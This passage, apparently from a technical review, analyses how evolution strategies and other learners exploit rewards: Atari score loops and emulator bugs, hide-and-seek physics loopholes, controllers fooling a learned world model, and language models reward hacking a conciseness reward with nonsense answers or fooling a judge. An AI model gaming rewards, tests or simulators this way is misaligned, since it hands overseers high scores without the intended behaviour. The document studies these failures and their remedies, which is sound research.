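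Wilson and colleagues list an even more suspicious score without comment. Their programs averaged 993,010 points in Defender, a space shooter, and the five runs differed by less than 1%. HyperNEAT had scored 14,620 from the screen, and the human record in the 2014 study was 550,000. Allowing for the repeated actions, an episode could last no more than about 24,000 frames, so the programs would have had to average over 40 points per frame. That is implausible in a game that awards points for shooting things one at a time. A score loop, a bug in the game or a fault in reading the score could explain the result. Wilson and colleagues count Defender among the games in which their method beat every other program, but that result has very little value without a recording.

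Some of the evolved programs were more complex. In Boxing, the program by Wilson and colleagues follows its opponent around the ring, advances with a series of jabs and pins it against the ropes. In Pong, one of the 2014 players learned a return that the computer's paddle could not reach. Both exploit weaknesses in a computer-controlled opponent, as a good human player would.

### Going for the big rewards

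The 2018 runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues that produced the Q\*bert exploits also produced milder distortions in Alien and Space Invaders. In both games, the evolved players went after the largest unclipped rewards.

In the maze game Alien, the player clears alien eggs from the corridors of a spaceship while aliens give chase. The evolved player collected an item that made it temporarily invincible, went straight to the place where new aliens appear, and killed them for points as they emerged. It could not tell when the invincibility had run out. The three canonical ES runs averaged between 4,581 and 5,879 points after full training, compared with 6,875 for the professional tester in Wilson and colleagues' table.

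The designers of Alien intended the item as a temporary escape and a chance to strike back, and they awarded points for killing aliens, so the evolved player uses it more or less as they planned, though it pursues little else. A skilled human would consider waiting where computer-controlled aliens appear a sensible tactic, even though players of online games complain when opponents do the same to newcomers. The evolved player executes the tactic poorly because it doesn't leave at the right time.

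In Space Invaders, the task is to shoot rows of descending invaders before they land. The best evolved player also hit the high-scoring mothership every time it crossed the top of the screen, a legitimate tactic that human players use too. The evolved player averaged 2,186 points, compared with 1,652 for the professional tester.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues plausibly attribute this behaviour to the unclipped rewards. With DQN's clipping, the mothership would be worth no more than any other invader, and players would have little reason to aim for it. But they did not train a second set of players with clipped rewards, so they couldn't show how much of the behaviour comes from the lack of clipping. It also isn't obvious that the clipped version is closer to what the designers wanted, since they gave the mothership its high value to tempt players.

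A player can also neglect the main goal for reasons unrelated to the reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the aim is to eat all the pellets in a maze, NEAT evolved an aggressive player that chased ghosts and left many pellets uneaten. The software that located objects on the screen did not pick up the pellets, as Hausknecht and colleagues explain in their caption, so the network could not see them. On a recording, however, the player's behavior looks like the same pursuit of bonuses as in Alien.

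## Exploits of the simulator: repeatable games, emulator faults and learned models

In Ms. Pac-Man, the fault was in software that researchers had placed between the game and the network. Policies always train through software of this kind, which includes an emulator, code that reads the score from memory and, in some experiments, a neural network trained to imitate the game. The search raises the score that this software returns, so exploiting a flaw in it can earn as many points as exploiting a bug in the game itself.

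### Playing from noise

Early versions of the ALE ran each game identically every time, so a player could do well by repeating a good list of moves without looking at the screen. Machado and colleagues explain that a reset can leave different values in the emulated console's timers, registers and memory, but the ALE includes code to ensure that each game always starts in the same state.

Hausknecht and colleagues used a noise test to measure how far a network could get by learning a fixed sequence of joystick moves. The network's only input was a 16 × 21 grid of random values generated from a fixed seed, so the patterns appeared in the same order in every episode. The networks had no memory, so the pattern alone determined the action, and each network repeated the same moves at the same frames.

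To compare results across 61 games, they converted each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average of all the methods on that game. These are the mean z-scores for the three methods that they tested on noise:

| Method | Object maps | Screen pixels | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.67 | not run | 0.09 |
| HyperNEAT | 0.34 | −0.46 | −0.78 |
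| Conventional neuroevolution | 0.08 | not run | −0.12 |

The networks that saw only noise easily beat random play and did about as well as SARSA(λ) agents. SARSA(λ) is an older reinforcement learning method that, like DQN, estimates the future reward of each action, but it uses a weighted sum of hand-designed features instead of a deep network. The comparison isn't quite even. The SARSA(λ) agents, whose scores came from earlier work, trained for 5,000 episodes per game, while the evolved networks had 15,000. On the other hand, the SARSA(λ) score for each game was the best of five versions. Even so, if a schedule of moves chosen without seeing the game can do about as well as a learning algorithm, the benchmark isn't measuring much about how either one responds to the game.

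NEAT and HyperNEAT did significantly better with object maps than with noise, so those networks were using their input. HyperNEAT playing from pixels, the most general player in the study, also tended to do better than HyperNEAT playing from noise, but the difference was not statistically significant, so memorised timing could account for much of its score.

### The Brute

Some of the researchers behind Machado and colleagues' paper wrote the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit this repeatability. It stores a tree of all the games it has played and has no neural network. Each node in the tree represents one exact history of every action and screen since the start of the game, and each branch from a node is an action the Brute has tried there.

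For each history h and action a, the Brute stores the most points it knows how to collect from that moment on:

q(h, a) = r + max q(h′, b), taken over all actions b

Here r is the reward for the action and h′ is the history that follows it. An untried action has a value of minus infinity. After each episode, the Brute applies the formula to each move, from last to first. One try per action is enough because the game is repeatable.

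Suppose the Brute's best game so far scores 300 points, 120 from the first 500 moves and 180 from the rest. In the next episode, it replays those 500 moves, tries something different at move 501, and collects 210 points from there. This is more than the 180 from the old branch, so the best known total rises to 330, and the next episode will follow the new branch. If the new branch had earned only 150 points, the Brute would have gone back to the old one.

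Most of the time, the Brute repeats the best game it knows. It takes a random action with a small probability that shrinks as it visits a node more often. The paper gives two formulas for this probability, 0.05/log(n + 1) and 0.005/log(n + 2), where n is the number of visits. They differ roughly tenfold, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which one the researchers used. Once the Brute leaves the known part of the tree, all actions are equally unknown, so it plays at random until the episode ends.

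This crude method beat DQN and an improved version of SARSA(λ) in two of five games after 50 million frames of training. In an earlier test with different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. It did badly in Freeway, averaging about one crossing, presumably because random moves rarely score there and the tree had almost no successes to build on.

### What sticky actions changed

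Machado and colleagues then repeated the experiment with sticky actions, which gave each frame a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. They trained and scored all three algorithms under this condition. The table gives average scores over the last 100 training episodes, first for the fully repeatable game and then for sticky actions.

| Game | The Brute | SARSA(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 / 308 | 4,173 / 3,411 | 3,501 / 3,123 |
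| Beam Rider | 1,132 / 428 | 2,098 / 1,851 | 4,687 / 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 / 0.0 | 32.1 / 31.8 | 32.2 / 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 / 81 | 1,340 / 1,204 | 1,397 / 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 / 148 | 723 / 583 | 673 / 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. DQN barely changed in most games.

The disturbance that did this delays a new action by only a third of a frame on average, or about six milliseconds. The action takes effect immediately with probability 0.75, one frame late with probability 0.25 × 0.75, and so on. Each action lasted five frames in these experiments, so an action failed to take effect at all only about once in a thousand times. A player that watches the screen can correct for such short delays. But the chance that 20 changes of action in a row all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If a late action alters the screen at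 all, the Brute is in a history it has never seen and has to play at random.

Machado and colleagues wanted noise that wouldn't make the games harder for algorithms that don't rely on repeatability. They mostly succeeded, though SARSA(λ) scored lower in all five games, by 10% to 19% in all but Freeway.

In a later result, O'Connor and colleagues' policies lost 77% of their score in Space Invaders, which is closer to the Brute's loss than to DQN's. Those policies had trained without sticky actions, so they faced a harsher test than DQN did. Still, a drop of that size suggests that a good part of their score depended on exact timing.

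No-op starts, the older remedy, are much weaker. Up to 30 idle actions give only 31 possible starting points, and after the start the game is as repeatable as before. In Freeway, the idle actions have no effect. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this protocol. The Q\*bert players of 2018 also had no-op starts but still got identical test scores early in training.

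Replacing some actions with random ones would disrupt memorised sequences more than sticky actions do, but it would also penalise good players. In Q\*bert, one wrong hop can send the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, a player can choose to do nothing just before landing on an edge cube, and the dangerous move will very probably have stopped repeating before the player lands.

Machado and colleagues had another reason to distrust repeatable games. In September 2017, five months before the preprint about the million-point player appeared, they wrote that a program could exploit bugs in Q\*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. They cited a personal communication from Ziyu Wang, who also worked on Atari players. They don't describe the bugs, which may or may not include either of the two that canonical ES found.

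### Two faults in Montezuma's Revenge

The ALE's designers made games repeatable on purpose, but other weaknesses were mistakes. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues had to deal with two such mistakes in Montezuma's Revenge in *First return, then explore* (2021).

Go-Explore relies heavily on the emulator. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, grouping similar-looking screens together. It picks a situation, restores the emulator's saved state, and takes random actions from there. When it finds a new situation, or a better route to a known one, it stores the list of actions that led there.

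Such a list is as fragile as the Brute's best game, so a second phase trains a neural network under sticky actions, using the recorded games as demonstrations. Training starts near the end of a recorded game. Once the network matches the recorded score from there, the starting point moves further back. In Montezuma's Revenge, the average score rose from 24,758 in the first phase to 43,791 in the second. In Gravitar it fell from 13,385 to 7,588, so some of what the first phase found there did not work under sticky actions.

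The first fault appeared when the team gave the exploration phase extra information, including the player's position, room, level and keys. The resulting networks played well enough to pass a million points, where the game's score counter rolls over to zero. If a player with 999,900 points earns 300 more, the counter shows 200, and the ALE calculates a reward of −999,700. After Ecoffet and colleagues fixed this error in the ALE, their networks averaged 1,731,645 points, compared with a human world record of 1.2 million.

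Other games probably have the same ceiling. Ecoffet and colleagues list first-phase scores for 55 games. None reaches a million, but eight are above 996,000, including Frostbite at 999,990, Yars' Revenge at 999,998 and Video Pinball at 999,999. Go-Explore kept the highest end-of-episode score, so a game that ended just before the rollover would replace one that went past it. In Q\*bert, the five runs averaged 999,975, the highest multiple of 25 below a million, so all five must have ended on that score.

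The 2018 Q\*bert agent would probably have reached the same score limit under a longer frame cap, because the ALE would have subtracted a million points when the score counter rolled over.

The second fault is that a player on the last life in the ALE's version of Montezuma's Revenge cannot move on to the next level, unlike in the original game. This affected a variant of Go-Explore that returns to earlier situations by playing its way there instead of restoring a saved state. Losing a life does not reduce the score, and the policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return quickly to the entrance of a room. It then often reached the treasure room at the end of a level on its last life and could go no further.

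Ecoffet and colleagues left this fault in place and, for this variant only, ended the episode at the first death. They say this avoids the bug without making the game easier, which seems right, since the player loses its spare lives. The change also stops the policy from using death as a shortcut, which the scoring rules allow but the game's designers presumably did not intend.

Both faults lowered scores, so neither was itself an exploit. This was luck, because a reading error that added a million points would have been just as easy to make, and the search would have favoured it.

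Montezuma's Revenge also has bugs that raise the score. An earlier preprint by the same team, *Go-Explore* (2019), reports that the search found a little-known one called the "treasure room curse". In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the best-scoring game used the bug. The researchers filtered out all games that triggered it before training their networks. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (March 2026) describes another, previously undocumented bug that a tree search found. The player jumps left from a rope towards a platform where a skull rolls back and forth. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it and repeat the trick indefinitely, collecting rewards without leaving the level.

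To block the trick, the 2026 paper used a program that compares a patch of 20 × 20 pixels with a stored image to check whether the player is in the room where the trick works. The program also makes a second visual check. If a reward arrives while both checks are positive, it ends that branch of the search. This remedy works, but it covers only one trick in one room, and somebody had to notice the trick first.

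### Loose physics

A search can find more to exploit in simulated physics than in an Atari emulator, because a physics engine only approximates the physical world. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected solutions, recounts an experiment in which Baker and colleagues used gradient-based reinforcement learning to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo.

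At first the playing area had no edge. The hiders picked up a piece of wall and ran away behind it forever, so they always won. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then learned to push a ramp through the wall by moving it into a corner at the right angle, so the seekers could no longer use it to climb into the hiders' shelter. The seekers learned to jump onto a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let players apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground.

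The failure in this experiment came from an assumption about movement that nobody had thought to build into the simulator. The reward itself was sound, since seekers received it for finding hiders and hiders received it for staying hidden. Dharna and colleagues conclude that designing an environment is often iterative: researchers close one loophole, train again, and check for others.

### Training inside a learned model

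Nobody writes the rules of a learned model. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a player entirely inside a neural network's imitation of Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player moves sideways to avoid them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

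They recorded 10,000 games of random play, then trained one network to compress each screen into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the player's action and its memory of earlier steps. It also predicted whether the player would die, and together these predictions were enough to replace the game.

The controller, which chose the actions, was a weighted sum with 1,088 parameters. CMA-ES adjusted these parameters to maximise survival time inside the world model. The controller never played the real game during training.

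In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the modelled monsters from firing during some games. In others, the player's movements made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks don't exist in VizDoom. They arose because the world model had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable for movements that random play rarely produces, and the search settled on movements where the errors helped the controller.

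The controller also received the world model's internal memory as input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to seeing the whole internal state of a game engine instead of just the screen. The controller could therefore react to signs of an approaching fireball that no ordinary player would see, and choose actions that pushed the model's memory into a state without a fireball.

### Turning up the temperature

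Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imitation less predictable. Their world model gives a probability distribution for the next step instead of a single prediction. The distribution has several separate peaks, which can stand for different events, such as a monster firing or holding its fire. The program draws the next step at random from this distribution, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is.

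In the usual form of this setting, the program raises each peak's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that a monster holds its fire and a 10% chance that it shoots. At τ = 1, these chances don't change. At τ = 1.3, the chance of a shot rises to about 16%. At τ = 0.1, it falls to about three in ten billion, so in practice the monster never shoots. Raising the temperature also widens the spread around each peak, which makes the fireballs' paths more erratic.

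Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game. The table gives average survival times with standard deviations. Each real-game average covers 100 games.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
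| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers achieved almost perfect scores in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. At τ = 0.10, the modelled monsters failed to shoot no matter what the player did, so the controller could score well without learning to dodge.

At τ = 1.15, the model was harder than the game it imitated. Fireballs moved erratically, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. A controller that coped with this survived longer in the real game than in training. It lasted 1,092 steps, compared with the previous best of 820 on a public leaderboard. At τ = 1.30, training became too difficult, and the score in the real game fell to just above the passing mark. The results varied less from game to game, though, so this controller seems to have learned a more cautious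 style.

The scores inside the model are a poor guide to which controller is best. They fall steadily as the temperature rises, while the real scores peak at a temperature of 1.15. Someone who had only the model would have picked the controller trained at 0.10, which was the worst of the five in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could choose the right temperature only because they could test the controllers in the real game. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the paper, again recommends a higher temperature as protection against exploits, but that advice alone does not determine which temperature to use.

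*World Models* also suggests a more direct repair for harder tasks. The trained controller plays the real game, the world model learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains again in the improved model. If a controller relies on movements that make fireballs vanish in the model, the recordings will contain many games in which it moves that way and the fireballs keep coming, so the model should stop making that mistake. Take Cover was simple enough that one round of training sufficed, so the experiment did not test how many rounds it would take to remove a persistent exploit.

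The problem has become more relevant since 2018. Dharna and colleagues, who include the VizDoom case in their 2026 collection, point out that researchers increasingly train agents in learned simulators and treat those simulators as if they were the real environment.

### What noise costs and what it leaves open

Sticky actions and a higher temperature both discourage exploits by adding randomness. An exploit that depends on an exact sequence of events, or on a narrow region where a learned model is wrong, stops earning reward when random changes keep disrupting it, while a strategy that works under many slightly different conditions keeps most of its reward.

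The protection can lower scores. Machado and colleagues reproduce results from a 2015 study in which Hausknecht and Peter Stone compared players evolved in fully repeatable games with players evolved under random disturbances, using 61 games. The players trained with disturbances held up better under several sorts of noise but scored lower when the games were repeatable. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly found that removing sticky actions made the problem much easier for the variant of Go-Explore that plays its way back to earlier situations. Scores with and without sticky actions are therefore not comparable, and Ecoffet and colleagues left results obtained without sticky actions, including Agent57's, out of their main comparison.

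Noise can also change which solution a search finds. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy road with a footbridge some distance away. If the search can save its progress between cars, it will eventually piece together a lucky dash straight across the road, which is shorter than the route over the bridge. If the traffic differs on every attempt and the robot has to start from the kerb each time, the dash almost never works, and the search is much more likely to choose the bridge.

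Other loopholes do not depend on luck or precise timing, so noise does not prevent them. In hide-and-seek, a player that can push itself along in mid-air can do so in almost any circumstances. Sticky actions would also not have fixed the score counter fault in Montezuma's Revenge, which appears only at a million points, far more than any earlier player had scored.

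## Why the search selects exploits, and whether gradient-based learning does so less

An evolution strategy exploits a game only if one of its candidates finds an exploit by chance and the exploit then becomes common among later candidates. Scoring whole episodes and selecting strictly both make this more likely. Random noise in the parameters makes it less likely, because an exploit that needs very exact parameters fails in most of the perturbed networks. Some researchers conclude from limited evidence in language models, not games, that evolution strategies exploit rewards less than gradient-based learning does.

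### Why loops and lost lives can pay

An evolution strategy ranks its candidates by their total scores, so a point earned in the twentieth minute counts as much as one earned in the first second. Salimans and colleagues list tolerance of very long time horizons as an advantage of the method, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues say it takes better account of long-term rewards than methods that discount them. A candidate that finds an endless scoring loop therefore gets full credit for every repetition until the frame cap ends the episode.

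Discounting would considerably weaken the incentive to exploit the Q\*bert glitch. A learner that discounts multiplies a reward t decisions away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The blinking pyramid yields about 39 points per decision, which adds up to nearly a million by the frame cap. If the points arrive evenly and γ is 0.99, a common setting, their discounted total when the blinking begins is at most 39/(1 − 0.99) = 3,900 points. The ordinary bonus for finishing a round is 3,100 points, so the learner would have only a mild reason to prefer the glitch. Clipping would distort the comparison further by counting every award as one point, whatever its size.

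Exploits can also depend on whether an episode continues after a lost life. The Krull player loses a life in every cycle of its loop, so it could never have completed a second cycle if training episodes had ended at the first lost life. The 2018 Atari runs also continued through all the lives, which made such exploits possible.

Evolution strategies don't require any of these choices. An experimenter could train one on discounted totals, or train a gradient-based learner with γ very close to 1 and unclipped rewards. Some of the apparent difference between the two families may therefore come from their usual settings.

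A more basic difference is how an evolution strategy explores. Each candidate keeps the same noise for a whole episode, so it behaves consistently throughout, even if oddly. When Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk, their evolution strategy found gaits that went sideways or backwards. They never saw such gaits from TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), a gradient-based method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Keeping up an odd behavior for a whole episode should help with exploits that need minutes of coordinated play. It should help less with exploits that need a single unusual action, because a learner that picks each action at random gets thousands of chances per episode to try it.

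### How far one lucky candidate moves the search

With the 2018 settings for canonical ES, only the best 50 of 798 candidates contribute to each update. If a single candidate stumbles on an exploit such as the blinking pyramid, it gets about 8% of the weight, and the 49 others, which played normally, share the rest. Noise vectors with 1.7 million entries are almost at right angles to one another, so the network moves about 8% of the way towards the candidate that found the exploit.

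If eight candidates hit the jackpot, they take the first eight places. With natural logarithms, the numerators of all 50 weights add up to 47.6, so the eight candidates' combined weight is (8 log 50.5 − log 8!)/47.6 = 20.8/47.6, or about 44%. The table extends this calculation and compares it with OpenAI ES at the same population size. OpenAI ES centres the ranks on zero, so its shares are fractions of the total absolute weight.

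| Candidates that hit the jackpot | Share of all candidates | Share of weight, canonical ES | Share of weight, OpenAI ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 8% | 0.25% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 44% | 2% |
| 50 | 6.3% | 100% | 12% |
| 213 | 27% | 100% | 39% |

Canonical ES gives rare successes disproportionate weight. A single successful candidate gets 66 times its proportional share, and 50 successful candidates get 16 times theirs. Those 50 receive all the weight, so a trick that fails in nine out of ten copies can still take over the search completely.

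The last row of the table corresponds to a success rate of 8 in 30, the rate at which the final Q\*bert policy triggered its bug. At that rate, there would be more than four hits for each of the 50 places, and hits would take less than four times their proportional share. The search would still favour more reliable networks, because they are more likely to be among the hits, but much less strongly than when the trick was new. This may be one reason the run ended with such an unreliable policy, though the run may also have been too short.

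The size of the top score does not affect these figures. Suppose the winner scores 981,400 and the other 49 selected candidates score 8,000 each. If the weights were proportional to the raw scores, the winner would have 71% of the total, and doubling its score would raise this to 83%. Canonical ES weights candidates by rank, so the winner has 8% in both cases. Ranking is meant to limit the influence of outliers, such as a candidate that triggers a bug by luck.

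But ranking also gives small exploits as much weight as large ones. A trick that scores 25 points more than the best honest play would receive the same 8% as the million-point bug. Ranking reduces the risk that one freak episode will change the network too much, but it doesn't favor honest improvements over exploits.

The effect weakens as the number of selected candidates, μ, grows. By the same formula, the top-ranked candidate would have 28% of the weight with μ = 10 and 1.5% with μ = 400, the smallest and largest values that Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried. They compared game scores but didn't report whether μ changed how often runs found exploits, which would have been easy to count and informative.

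When only one offspring scores well, its share of the update in OpenAI ES is about a thirtieth of its share in canonical ES. This is consistent with the Q\*bert results, where the only run that ended up using the bug was a canonical ES run, but three runs of each algorithm are far too few to establish a connection. The comparison also leaves out the learning rate, which can make the steps of OpenAI ES larger or smaller.

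An exploit that one network finds will spread only if networks partway towards that one also trigger it more often, so the exploit has to work across a region of parameter values.

### Averaging over a cloud of networks

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) centres its account of OpenAI ES on this requirement. A finite-difference method estimates the slope of the score at one point by making tiny changes to the parameters. An evolution strategy with larger noise instead maximises the average score over its cloud of candidates. The width of the cloud is fixed, so it can't shrink to fit a narrow region where only very exact parameters score well.

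They demonstrated this on artificial landscapes with two parameters. In one, the score rises along a path that steadily narrows. A finite-difference method followed the path to the end. An evolution strategy with a noise level of σ = 0.12 stopped partway, because further along too many of its samples would have fallen outside the path. It got further with a smaller σ. An exploit that depends on exact parameters resembles the far end of this path, so wide noise should keep the search away from it.

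Another landscape is shaped like a doughnut, with high scores around a small hole where the score is zero. With σ = 0.16, the evolution strategy settled in the middle of the hole. Most of the networks it sampled landed on the high-scoring ring, so their average score was high even though the central network scored zero.

Wide noise can also help a search reach distant rewards. In a third landscape, a strip with no reward separates the start from a better region. The finite-difference method stopped at the edge of the strip, while an evolution strategy with σ = 0.18 crossed it because some of its candidates had already landed on the far side. Such a search could also reach an exploit that lies beyond a stretch of bad play, as the second Q\*bert bug may.

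To test the idea on a realistic problem, Lehman and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to walk, using networks with about 167,000 weights. They compared an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, and from each method they took ten networks that scored about 6,000 points. They made 1,000 copies of each network, perturbed with noise of standard deviation 0.02, and tested each copy 100 times. They measured robustness as the median score of the copies divided by the original network's score.

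The evolution strategy's networks were significantly more robust than those of the genetic algorithm or TRPO. The comparison somewhat favours the evolution strategy, because it had trained with noise of the same size as the test noise. The genetic algorithm had trained with noise about a ninth as large, since larger mutations made its training unstable. But when Lehman and colleagues tested with the smaller noise, the genetic algorithm's networks were still less robust than those of TRPO, which uses no parameter noise. Training with perturbations therefore doesn't by itself make a network tolerate them. Averaging over the perturbations seems to be the important part.

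This supports the claim that evolution strategies avoid narrow solutions, but it is weak evidence about exploits with very large payoffs. Suppose perturbed Q\*bert networks normally score 8,000 points, and 1% of them trigger the bug and score 981,400. The cloud's average is then 0.99 × 8,000 + 0.01 × 981,400, or about 17,700. The second-best Q\*bert network of 2018 averaged 16,673, so a search that maximised the raw average would select the cloud with the rare bug over it. Averaging removes exploits that are both narrow and modest in payoff. Using ranks limits the effect of a huge score, but canonical ES then discards all the failures that would have lowered the average.

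Tolerance of parameter noise also doesn't imply tolerance of other changes. Lehman and colleagues thought it might extend to noise in the environment but left the question open. The Atari results are discouraging, since Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that both of their algorithms often found policies that were not robust to different starts of the same game. The weakest of the three long canonical Q\*bert runs, for example, averaged 5,137 points with a standard deviation of 4,094, although only the no-op start varied between episodes. The search samples hundreds of parameter vectors per iteration but tests each in only one episode, and therefore on a single start.

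### Rewarding a language model for short answers

The most direct claim that evolution strategies exploit rewards less comes from *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, a poster accepted at ICML 2026. The February 2026 version describes an experiment that rewarded the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct only for how concise its answers were. The reward didn't depend on correctness, so giving short, wrong answers was an obvious way to exploit it.

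The comparison was with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a gradient-based method widely used for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Users often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed.

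GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered in short strings of nonsense symbols when β, the weight of its penalty for moving away from the original model, was 0 or 0.01. The evolution strategy had no such penalty, but none of its runs produced a model that answered this way. The table gives means and standard deviations over four runs per setting, for settings whose mean reward exceeded 0.85. The averages leave out any model that exploited the reward.

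| Method and setting | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

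The evolution strategy achieved the highest reward in the table, so it didn't avoid the nonsense by learning less. Its results also varied much less between runs. It was easier to use safely on this task because it didn't require finding the right β first.

The paper gives two reasons for the difference. First, GRPO draws every word at random, so it has many chances to produce one rewarding symbol and then reinforce it, whereas the evolution strategy's perturbed models always output their most likely next word and vary only through their parameters. Second, the evolution strategy averages over a cloud of perturbed models. A single exploiting model is rarely surrounded by other high-scoring models, so the cloud is unlikely to settle there.

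Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate them because the methods differed in how they produced answers as well as in how they updated the model. A better test would shrink σ until the evolution strategy behaved like a finite-difference method and check whether the nonsense appeared. The paper calls its account of smoothing a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. Its impact statement makes the stronger claim that evolution strategies are inherently less susceptible to reward hacking. It cites Lehman and colleagues in support, but they measured resistance to parameter noise and did not test a flawed reward.

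The sample is also small. The table includes eight evolution strategy runs without an exploit, but if the true rate were 25%, eight clean runs in a row would still happen about one time in ten. The paper doesn't give the number of GRPO runs that exploited the reward, so a reader can't calculate how likely the difference is to arise by chance. GRPO also stopped producing nonsense with a weak penalty (β = 0.0167), while scoring almost as well as the best evolution strategy setting. These results all come from one model, one reward and one kind of exploit.

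This version of the method converts each reward to a z-score among the 30 perturbed models instead of ranking them, so the protection can't come from ranking. If one model gets a very high reward and the other 29 have equal scores, the winner's z-score is √29, or about 5.4, and each of the others has −0.19. The size of the winning reward again makes no difference. But the winner now has half of the total absolute weight, compared with 8% in canonical ES. A lone exploit would therefore influence this algorithm more than it did canonical ES, which found the Q\*bert bug.

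### Better models from worse candidates

Lucky candidates may not drive the search in language models at all. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. At each iteration, they tested both the central model and the 30 perturbed models. Partway through training, all the perturbed models began to score worse than the central model, yet the central model continued to improve.

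In a space with billions of dimensions, all the noise vectors have nearly the same length, so each does about the same general damage to the model. The remaining differences between the perturbed models show which directions are better. Averaging 30 vectors keeps the useful part and cancels much of the rest, and the resulting step is small enough to avoid the damage. When Dailey and colleagues instead moved a short distance towards the single best candidate each time, the model improved more slowly.

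In that regime, no candidate scores higher than the network at the centre, so the Q\*bert account, in which one lucky candidate finds an exploit and the others follow, wouldn't apply. The search can still move towards an exploit if the score rises gradually in that direction. This makes the Q\*bert bug weak evidence about language models, and language-model runs without exploits weak evidence about Atari.

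The result also complicates the averaging argument. Late in the Sudoku run, models perturbed with the noise used in training scored several standard deviations below the central model, so the central model was not on a broad plateau where every neighbour did equally well. It may still have been on flatter ground than a model trained with GRPO would have been, but Dailey and colleagues did not compare the two.

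If flat regions protect against exploits, gradient-based learning can be made to favour them too. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derived a link between flatness at the point where training ends and the accuracy of a learned reward there. They added a term that penalises large gradients, which steers training towards flatter regions. The trained models no longer fooled a language model judging their mathematics, and they focused less on formatting when a fixed rule gave the reward. This supports the smoothing argument but weakens the case for evolution strategies in particular.

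### The dispute over drift and forgetting

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* treats the low KL divergence in its results as a sign that the method finds a different kind of solution, with smaller side effects. Several 2026 studies of those side effects disagree about how serious they are.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown while checking its performance on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 iterations, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

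Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explained the distance as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have almost no effect on the reward, so the noise along them doesn't cancel completely and accumulates over iterations. For d parameters, T iterations, N candidates and learning rate α, the expected distance moved is about α√(dT/N). With about four billion parameters, α = 0.00075 and N = 30, the formula predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 iterations, and they measured 87.3. After 400 iterations, the predicted and measured distances were both 173, while GRPO had moved 1.8.

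Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in succession. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. After the first task, the evolution strategy had the lower KL divergence on that task (0.21 compared with 0.38), a result similar to that in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. But low divergence is not a general property of evolution strategies, because later training also changed the model's behaviour on tasks it wasn't being trained on. Training on mathematics shifted its chemistry answers by 0.62, compared with 0.01 for GRPO.

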